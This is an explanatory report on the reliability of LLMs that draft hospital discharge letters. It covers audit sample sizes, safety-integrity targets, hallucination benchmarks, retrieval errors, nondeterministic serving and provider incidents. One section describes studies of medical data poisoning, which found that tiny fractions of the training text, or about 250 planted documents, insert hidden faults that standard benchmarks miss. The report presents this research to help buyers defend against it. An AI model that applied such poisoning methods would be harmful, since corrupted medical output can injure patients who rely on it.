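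The auditors also have to recognise the errors. If they miss half of the harmful ones, 30,000 apparently clean letters only support a claim that the rate is below 2 in 10,000, and the hospital needs 60,000 to support its original claim. At ten minutes a letter, even the smaller audit takes 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work.

Because the hospital's limit applies to letters that reach patients, the audit has to use letters that doctors have reviewed and signed. The sample it needs is nearly four months of the hospital's output. Testing each control separately would need fewer letters, but the hospital would then have to work out how the controls perform together.

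### Targets in safety engineering

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level covers a band of failure rates, and the table shows its upper limit. The standard has one scale for systems that act only when something goes wrong, about once a year at most, and another for systems in frequent or continuous use. The test lengths follow from the zero-failure rule.

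| Level | Failures on demand, below | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free operation for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

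These targets would apply to an LLM that carried out a safety function itself, such as closing a valve when pressure rises too high, but not to one that drafted maintenance reports, discharge letters, legal briefs or credit memos.

The hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000 nevertheless matches the limit for SIL 4. The comparison is loose, because a failed shutdown can cause an explosion and a harmful letter usually affects one patient. But the limit is more demanding than it looks. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear industry guidelines at the time never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 1 in 10,000.

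Civil aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from a given system over 30 years. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, the target doesn't seem too strict. It would apply to an LLM that moved an aircraft's control surfaces, but not directly to one that summarised maintenance logs for an engineer.

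The aviation figure excludes software faults. The industry's software guidelines set no numerical error rate because their drafters found no way to estimate one with enough confidence. Developers have to follow good practice and document it instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that software faults are part of the risk to passengers, even if no one can measure them.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

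A single system that fails at a rate of once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing. Testing it to show that rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies of the system running in parallel, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years. They then examined two ways of avoiding such long tests and rejected both.

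One way to show that a system meets its target is to find and fix faults, then predict the final failure rate from the improvement so far. In one program that Butler and Finelli studied, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they calculated that the program would reach their target after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns at far lower levels of reliability. After 40 failures in a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing finds the easily triggered faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less.

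The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But showing that they fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as showing the failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

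Butler and Finelli did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can test against the ten-hour target in about 16 months. Discharge letters look like this, since software can generate drafts far faster than the hospital needs them. But someone has to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli also noted.

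Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the simulation and the method of judging its results could be trusted. This is a bigger problem for free text than for a flight controller. A program can check whether a simulated aircraft stayed level, but judging a letter takes a clinician or a judge model (a second LLM asked whether the output is acceptable), and both make mistakes.

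The same limit applies to the hospital's rarest error. To show that fewer than one letter in a million wrongly gives a daily dose of methotrexate, the hospital would need three million error-free letters, or 30 years of output. It would do better to block that instruction with a fixed rule, which engineers can test directly.

### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than tests of the finished product. A developer's good record helps less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in all ten past projects and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance of success in the next project is 11 in 12. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far too high when failure means missing a safety target.

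Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may still be wrong about the world. Nobody has a formal specification of a correct discharge letter, so proof is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. For instance, engineers might prove that no letter can leave the system without a doctor's signature.

Small, gradual changes can also build trust, provided that each version stays in service long enough to establish a track record. This approach suits LLMs poorly, because a new model version can change the output everywhere at once. The previous version's record may then provide little evidence of how the new one will perform.

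Combining several kinds of evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but not a claim thousands of times stronger. Littlewood and Strigini show this with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. An observer with no earlier opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer must already have believed before the test that the system could run for roughly that long.

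Their most practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that complex software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. For example, an LLM might propose a valve setting while a separate, simple device enforces the pressure limit. The strict reliability target then applies to the device, as long as the LLM can't alter or disable it.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their main conclusion but rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for all software. The failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They also wanted every claimed rate to come with a level of confidence, and complained that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what failure rate they could claim for a system built by its recommended methods.

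Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is worthwhile where it is feasible, even if standards can't require it everywhere, because a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For discharge letters, measuring an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is feasible but expensive.

### How often current models are wrong

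Without controls, even the best models get a sizeable share of hard factual questions wrong. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and business, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience* page.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, on the current version of the AA-Omniscience benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%.

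The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, not how often it is wrong overall. GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort has a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its accuracy is below Fable's 79%, so at least 21% of its responses were not fully correct, and at least about 12% of all its answers were wrong (59% of 21%). Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has a rate of only 4%, so it gets at most 4% of all questions wrong.

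Models have improved quickly. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real gain is probably larger than the difference in scores.

None of these figures can replace the hospital's 2%, because the result depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a gap that wide probably has more to do with the tests than with the models.

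AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, whereas a discharge letter should come from the patient's record. A model may copy a medication list correctly without knowing much about obscure drugs, or overlook a line in the notes despite knowing a lot. Test makers also drop easy questions to keep the test useful, while a hospital treats whatever mix of easy and hard cases arrives.

A better overall score doesn't guarantee better results on a given task either. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's general index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software, because it left out key facts more often. Omissions are also a common error in discharge letters.

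Some benchmarks are closer to real work. The firm runs one on long medical records and another on 120 legal tasks, where work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit. Even a perfect score on the 120 tasks would show only that the error rate was below about 2.5%.

The hospital therefore has to measure its own rate, and a rough estimate takes little effort. If clinicians check 300 drafts and find six harmful errors, the estimate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 4.3%. That is accurate enough to show how far the controls must reduce the rate, but the sample is far too small to show that they have reduced it that far.

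### The human process as the standard

Supporters of LLMs can object that a limit of 1 in 10,000 is unfair if doctors don't meet it. Suppose doctors writing without the tool make a harmful medication error in 1% of letters, or 1,000 a year, and the LLM with all its controls would reduce that to 300. A hospital that rejected the tool for missing a limit of ten a year would keep the more dangerous process. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning in some cases, such as robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk if human surgeons are known to fail often.

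For the argument to hold, the hospital should compare letters that doctors wrote and checked in the usual way with LLM drafts that have passed the guardrails and a doctor's review. Auditors should apply one definition of harm to both, for similar patients, without knowing who wrote which letter. The Dutch study of discharge letters hid authorship from its raters.

Two systems can make the same number of errors but pose different risks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that "no worse than before" is often ambiguous. They give the example of a new alarm that may miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, so that its effect on safety depends on how operators respond. Similarly, an LLM might make fewer small dosing errors than doctors but occasionally list a drug that the patient has never taken. The hospital would have to weigh errors by severity as well as count them.

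A comparison also takes fewer letters than an absolute test. To detect a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% risk of a false positive, auditors would need about 4,700 letters from each process. But the result would show only that the new process is better than the old one. A hospital that regards 1,000 harmful letters a year as unacceptable can adopt a tool that reduces the number to 300 while still aiming for ten.

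The comparison with fallible people is a much weaker argument for aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems, because an LLM would often replace conventional equipment that has a long service record.

Often nobody has measured the human error rate. Drapeau observed this of drug makers, which the draft Annex 22 would require to compare an LLM's error rate with the human one. Without that measurement, the claim that an LLM is "no worse than a doctor" is a guess. A figure from another hospital won't settle it, because studies define errors differently.

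The hospital can usually estimate the human error rate from its own archive. If auditors check 3,000 old letters and find 30 harmful errors, the rate is about 1%, and probably between 0.7% and 1.4%. This audit is best done before the launch, while the old letters still reflect current patients, drugs and staff. If the records are too poor to audit, doctors can write some letters without the tool during a trial, so that auditors can compare them directly with letters produced using it. If the hospital can do neither, it has to judge the tool against its absolute limit.

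## Checking the training data and the documents the model is given

The hospital can't get down to ten harmful letters a year if the information behind the letters is wrong, because a model that copies a wrong dose accurately still produces a wrong letter. Faulty information can come from the model's training data or from the documents that the software puts into the prompt. The hospital can inspect and correct its own documents, but it can do little about the training data except test for the effects.

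### Listing what an output depends on

Control of data starts with a list of sources for one particular use. Someone who knows the software and someone who knows the ward can take a few finished letters and trace each statement back to its origin. "Take 5 mg of bisoprolol once a day" should come from the medication list, while a sentence explaining that bisoprolol slows the heart may come from the model's training. For the imaginary hospital, the list might look like this:

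| Source | Owner | Date to record | Coverage | Who can change it | How a fault would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's supplier | The supplier's stated cut-off | Unknown to the hospital | The supplier and, indirectly, anyone who publishes online | Rarely; perhaps an odd statement about an uncommon drug |
| Medication list | The admitting ward | When staff last confirmed it with the patient | Prescribed drugs, but often not those bought without a prescription | Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and automatic imports | A conflict with the pharmacy's record or the patient's account |
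| Ward notes | The treating team | The time of each entry | Only what staff wrote down | Anyone on the team | A contradiction between entries; a missing entry may never show |
| Prescribing guideline | The hospital pharmacy | The date of the edition | Common drugs and doses | The guideline's editors | A letter recommends a dose that the pharmacy has withdrawn |

If staff can't say how they would notice a fault in a source, they need a second source to compare it with. Fewer people should be able to edit the guideline than a patient's medication list, because a mistake in the guideline can affect every letter that draws on it, while a wrong entry in the list affects only that patient's letters.

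### Gaps in the training data

Hospitals usually don't know what data their model was trained on. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the training sets as massive, often unknown and typically opaque to the institutions that use the models. A hospital can ask its supplier for the training data's cut-off date, languages and main types of source, but it has no way to check the answers.

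The gap after the training cut-off date is the simplest to deal with. A model has no information about a drug warning issued after that date unless the software supplies it in the prompt. Retracted findings are harder to deal with because the journal publishes only one short notice, while the original article and everything that cited it may remain online. A model trained after the retraction may therefore still repeat the finding.

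Training data also covers medical topics unevenly. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a 2025 article in Nature Medicine, includes counts of medical terms in The Pile, a public collection of text that developers have used to train LLMs. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. Newer models train on far more text, so the counts are out of date. But Kalai and colleagues showed that models make more errors on facts that appear rarely in training, so the ranking is still a concern for discharge letters, which contain many medicine names.

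Patients with rare diseases or from small minority groups face a similar problem. Kellogg and colleagues expect an LLM to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. A hospital can measure its error rate separately for each group, but small groups give weak evidence. If only 300 letters a year concern patients with a certain disease, and an audit of all 300 finds no errors, the hospital can conclude only that the error rate for that group is probably below 1%.

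### Test cases the model has already seen

The draft Annex 22 tries to prevent contamination, which makes a model look better than it is, by separating test data from training data. Suppose the hospital tests a model on 300 cases, half of which were in the training data. If the model gets all the familiar cases right and 4% of the new ones wrong, the test will show an error rate of 2%. In normal use every patient is new, so the hospital would get 4,000 wrong drafts a year when it expected 2,000.

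A buyer without access to the training data usually can't rule this out. Discharge letters are especially likely to be what Drapeau calls "functionally identical" documents, since two routine letters about hip replacements may differ in little more than the name and the dates.

The risk that a model has already seen the test cases depends on where they come from. Published exam questions and benchmark cases may well be in the training data, along with discussions of the answers. Confidential letters from a hospital's archive probably aren't, unless the supplier has trained on that hospital's records. This is a good reason to trust a small test on local letters more than a high score on a public medical exam.

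Testing can itself cause contamination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) note that researchers could access these products only by sending their test questions to the companies that sell them. A company could then correct the particular errors the researchers found without solving the general problem. A hospital can forbid its supplier to train on test cases, but it can't easily verify that the supplier has complied. It can also keep some cases back for a final test, though it can use them as a fresh test only once.

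### Corrupted training text

Someone could also plant false information in the text that developers collect from the internet. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this with medical misinformation in a Nature Medicine article. Replacing 0.001% of the training text, or one token in 100,000, made the models trained on it more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical LLMs, so a buyer who relied on those scores wouldn't have noticed the problem.

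A larger experiment suggests that an attacker may need less text than even a tiny percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of several sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a fault that stayed hidden in ordinary use. If the number needed doesn't grow with the training set, training on more text protects models less than developers had assumed.

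The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, stresses the experiment's limits. The planted fault was simple and low-stakes, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, and the fault must survive the later stages of training.

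The experiments show that a good benchmark score is poor evidence of clean training data, but neither shows that anyone has corrupted a model that hospitals use. For a hospital, mistakes in its own records are probably the more pressing danger, since they can happen without an attacker.

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though their overall score for the method implies that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The method does not need access to the training data, but the database contains only general knowledge. It could catch a letter that recommends the wrong drug for a disease but miss one that gives a patient a normal dose meant for someone else.

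### How retrieval fails

Retrieval makes the model less dependent on its training data, but it adds four steps: splitting documents into passages, indexing them, ranking them and inserting the top-ranked ones into the prompt. A fault at any step can leave the model with the wrong information.

The software first splits documents into passages, since a prompt has room for only a small part of an archive. A cut in the wrong place separates a fact from its context. If the heading "Stopped on admission" ends up in one passage and the drug names in the next, the model may receive a list of drugs with no sign that they were stopped. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a tool for searching US state laws, handles this by attaching definitions, cross-references and the parent provision to each passage.

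Indexing puts the passages into a searchable form, and retrieval can't find anything outside the index. STARA indexed only statutes, so it missed rules that some states had put in regulations. An index can also be out of date. If a hospital rebuilds its index every night, a letter drafted in the afternoon won't include a dose change a doctor made that morning.

Next, the software ranks passages by how well they match the request, usually in wording or meaning. Similar text can be irrelevant. When Magesh and colleagues asked one product about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", which is a different concept. Designers sometimes filter the passages first to save computing, and this can remove the right one. STARA missed 69 provisions it should have found, 24 of them on two questions where the wording of state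 laws varies widely. Afane and colleagues think its keyword filters discarded some relevant passages before the model could assess them.

Finally, the software inserts the best passages into the prompt. Inserting too much text can be as harmful as inserting too little. Kellogg and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Staff report missing information in each kind, but too rarely to suggest a pattern. The hospital has to pool the reports to discover that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length.

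The model may misread a passage even when the right one is in the prompt. The mix of retrieval and reasoning errors varies by product. In Magesh and colleagues' study, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the false or misleading answers from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the figures were 20% and 61%. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than the Westlaw product. A hospital can make the same comparison for its own software if the software saves the retrieved passages with every draft.

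### Error rates in legal research

The best public measurements of retrieval come from law, where researchers can check answers against published cases and statutes. Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions, 40 of them copied verbatim from an existing benchmark and bar exam practice material. They registered the questions publicly before testing so they couldn't later choose ones that made the products look bad. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

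Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's product was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six and gave incomplete answers to 62%, either declining to answer or citing no source. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Some of the vendors had advertised that their products avoided hallucinations or gave "hallucination-free" citations.

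These rates describe old systems and deliberately difficult questions. LLRX, a legal research website, notes that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that the AI products were more accurate than the lawyers. However, participation was voluntary, and one vendor withdrew before publication.

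Results from 2026 are mixed. Afane and colleagues tested three tools on 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right, Lexis+ AI 64% and STARA 83%, on a test where always answering "yes" would score about 50%. Some of the researchers had helped to develop STARA, and the comparison somewhat favours it because Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question forced them to cut the background they gave that tool. In a small check of Lexis+ AI, 12 of 24 answers changed depending on how many states the user searched at once.

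Language models can give flawed answers even when they are supplied with relevant documents. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defence lawyers put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM. The tool had a small set of relevant briefs, but 66% of its answers had problems, including a failure to deal with legal nuance.

The best search method can also depend on the model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of the two on questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%. On the civil code, GPT-5's share was lower with a keyword search (8%) than with a search by meaning (22%), while GPT-4's was higher (15% against 10%). An organisation that changes its model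 therefore has to test its retrieval again.

Das and colleagues then tried 142 new questions from an outside legal expert and concluded that the main trends held. But GPT-5 with keyword search, the best system in the first test, did much worse on the new civil code questions, going from 8% to 34%, level with a much weaker model. A buyer who had chosen it based on the first test would have got worse results than expected, which is a strong argument for testing systems on one's own questions.

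Lawyers continue to submit court filings that contain AI errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Most of the cases that Afane and colleagues knew of involved general chatbots, but specialised tools can also cause problems. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

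### The outdated medication list

Some wrong answers cite genuine sources. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI described a constitutional test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that described the old test and that no court had overturned. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and contained the rule would have approved the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for this reason that evaluators should check both whether the citation is real and whether the source has authority for the claim at the relevant date and in the relevant jurisdiction.

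The same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose a family doctor halves a patient's bisoprolol from 10 mg to 5 mg a day because her heart is beating too slowly. When she is admitted to hospital three weeks later, the hospital's medication list still says 10 mg. The model copies that dose into her discharge letter, and the grounding check passes the letter because it matches the list. The hospital doctor checks the same list and signs. The patient goes home and takes twice the dose she should.

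The model and the grounding check both worked as designed, and the doctor compared the letter with the record as the procedure requires. But all three relied on the same wrong entry. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several controls at once.

Suppose 200 of the hospital's 2,000 wrong drafts come from outdated lists. If the controls caught every other error but checked these letters only against the list, 200 harmful letters would still go out each year, 20 times the hospital's limit. An audit of 30,000 letters would include about 60 of these errors, but auditors who used the hospital's list as the standard would mark them all as correct. The hospital could then report, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1 in 500.

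### Finding faults in the sources

The easiest remedy is to date the medication lists. The hospital can record when someone last confirmed each list with the patient, print that date beside the draft and block any letter whose list nobody has confirmed since admission. In the bisoprolol case, this would send a nurse or pharmacist back to the patient. But a recent date doesn't prove that anyone checked the list, because staff under pressure may confirm it without reading it, and an automatic import may put today's date on old information.

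A current document can also contain expired material. Afane and colleagues found that state codes still included rules that had stopped applying years earlier, such as a Michigan formula for benefits that began before October 2000. The tool quoted the date but still presented the formula as Michigan's method. Each entry therefore needs a date, as does the whole document, and the model's instructions should state whether expired entries count.

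Keeping old versions also helps the hospital correct errors. If it stores the exact list and guideline used for each letter, it can find every letter affected by a fault it discovers later. This doesn't prevent the first error, but it can shorten the time that patients spend on the wrong dose.

A second record can reveal outdated entries that a date check misses. Software could compare the hospital's list with the pharmacy's record of what it dispensed and send any disagreement to a pharmacist. To reduce the harmful letters from 200 to ten, this comparison would have to catch 95% of the outdated entries, and the remaining ten letters would still use up the hospital's entire limit. It would catch far fewer if the pharmacy got its information from the hospital, because both records would contain the same mistake. Even a separate record can be wrong or incomplete, because a patient may collect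 a medicine and never take it, and many drugs are available without a prescription.

When two records disagree, auditors shouldn't automatically trust either one. Afane and colleagues compared STARA's results with a reference list that government lawyers had spent six months compiling. STARA appeared to have reported 181 provisions that didn't exist, but when the researchers read the statutes, they found that the lawyers had missed 135 real provisions among them. Correcting the list raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. Hospital auditors will likewise need to check with the patient or the prescriber when two records conflict.

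Test cases written after the model's training cut-off are less likely to have appeared in its training data, but they won't reveal that a patient's medication list is outdated if the correct answers come from that list. For at least part of the test, a pharmacist should establish what each patient actually takes by checking with the patient, the family doctor and the pharmacy before anyone looks at the model's draft. The hospital can also add outdated entries to copies of old records, run the copies through the whole process and count how many of those entries reach a signed letter. This trial tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

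## Keeping the model and its serving software stable

Even if the medication lists are accurate, the hospital's test results apply only while the drafting tool stays the same. The model's weights are one part of a larger system, and a change in any part can alter later letters. The table assumes a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers.

| Part | What a change can do | Who can change it |
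|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alter any answer | The provider |
| System prompt | Alter length, tone and what the model leaves out | The hospital, or the vendor of a finished application |
| Sampling settings | Add or remove random variation | The hospital, where the provider allows it |
| Numerical precision | Round probabilities differently | The provider |
| Batching (processing several requests together) | Round probabilities differently | The provider's software, as demand rises and falls |
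| Hardware and its software | Round probabilities differently or introduce bugs | The provider |
| Filters | Block an answer that used to get through | The provider |

The hospital can't see most of these changes, which makes change control of the kind that the draft Annex 22 demands difficult.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Switching off random sampling doesn't make a model fully deterministic, because the probabilities themselves can shift slightly between runs.

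The shift comes from rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how changes in batch size can make an LLM give different answers to the same prompt. A server handles several customers' requests together and chooses a fast way to divide up the sums for a batch of that size. When demand changes, so do the batch size, the order of the additions and the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the model may now choose the other one, which changes the rest of the text. Engineers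 often blame the processor's many cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the paper rejects this explanation for LLMs because the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result every time.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

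The engineers then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running LLMs, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw numbers behind each next token while varying the batch, how the software split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. Three of the four deterministic setups matched every time with one Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every category with a Gemma model. A small mismatch may never change a word, but an organisation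 that needs repeatable text should test the mode on its own model.

These modes can also be slow. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard delay per token, and reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times with a new method. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%. A provider with many customers therefore has a reason not to offer the option. Customers can't always switch off sampling either. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting.

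### Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

Xin and colleagues also gave a Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems under light, medium and heavy load. With standard software, the load alone changed the final answer to 33 problems, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed, and the model got the same 84 problems wrong every time.

A hospital also rarely sends the same prompt twice, because each patient's record is different. Even a deterministic model can write a different letter when the notes contain one extra line. Repeatability is more useful after an error, because engineers can reproduce the bad letter exactly and look for the cause.

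Financial firms care more about repeatability, since auditors may ask them to reproduce a decision months later. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three financial tasks, with a total of 480 runs. At temperature 0, two small models (Qwen2.5 7B and Granite 8B) gave identical output in all 16 runs of every task. On questions about banks' annual reports, the share of identical outputs was 75% for Llama 70B and 56% for Mistral Medium. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 12.5% on every task.

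The two researchers, who work for IBM, the maker of Granite, conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Their evidence is too thin to support this, because even a perfect score over 16 runs is compatible with a true repeatability rate of about 81%. The study also didn't measure whether the outputs were correct. Model size is a doubtful explanation for the results, since Thinking Machines Lab made a model almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B fully repeatable in its test by changing only the serving software.

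Stability tests for systems that take actions need to compare those actions as well as the final answers. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate 50 invented data problems three times each. The model reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. For one record with a negative trade price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called the tool that escalates a problem to a person in only one. Khatchadourian also notes that agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

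### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

Faults in serving software can do more damage than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025, while the models and their names stayed the same.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September.

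On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made the software occasionally give a high probability to tokens that didn't belong. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault appeared in late August 2025, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 because the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. They believed new code had solved the underlying problem, but removing the workaround exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes, and the bug came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

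Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The results were also too noisy to show a small drop, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users had begun complaining in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary variation. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

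A hospital's own tests would probably have missed the first fault too. Suppose it affected 0.8% of drafts and made one in ten of those wrong. The error rate would rise from 2% to 2.08%. That change is too small to detect with any test set the hospital could afford, but the fault would add 80 wrong drafts over a year.

The faults also varied by host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic says the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. A hospital should therefore test the model on the service it will use.

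### Changes around an unchanged model

A similar problem occurred in 2026 without a server fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool and two related products to changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and restored the old setting on 7 April. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug instead cleared it at every later step, which made the tool forgetful until the company fixed the bug on 10 April.

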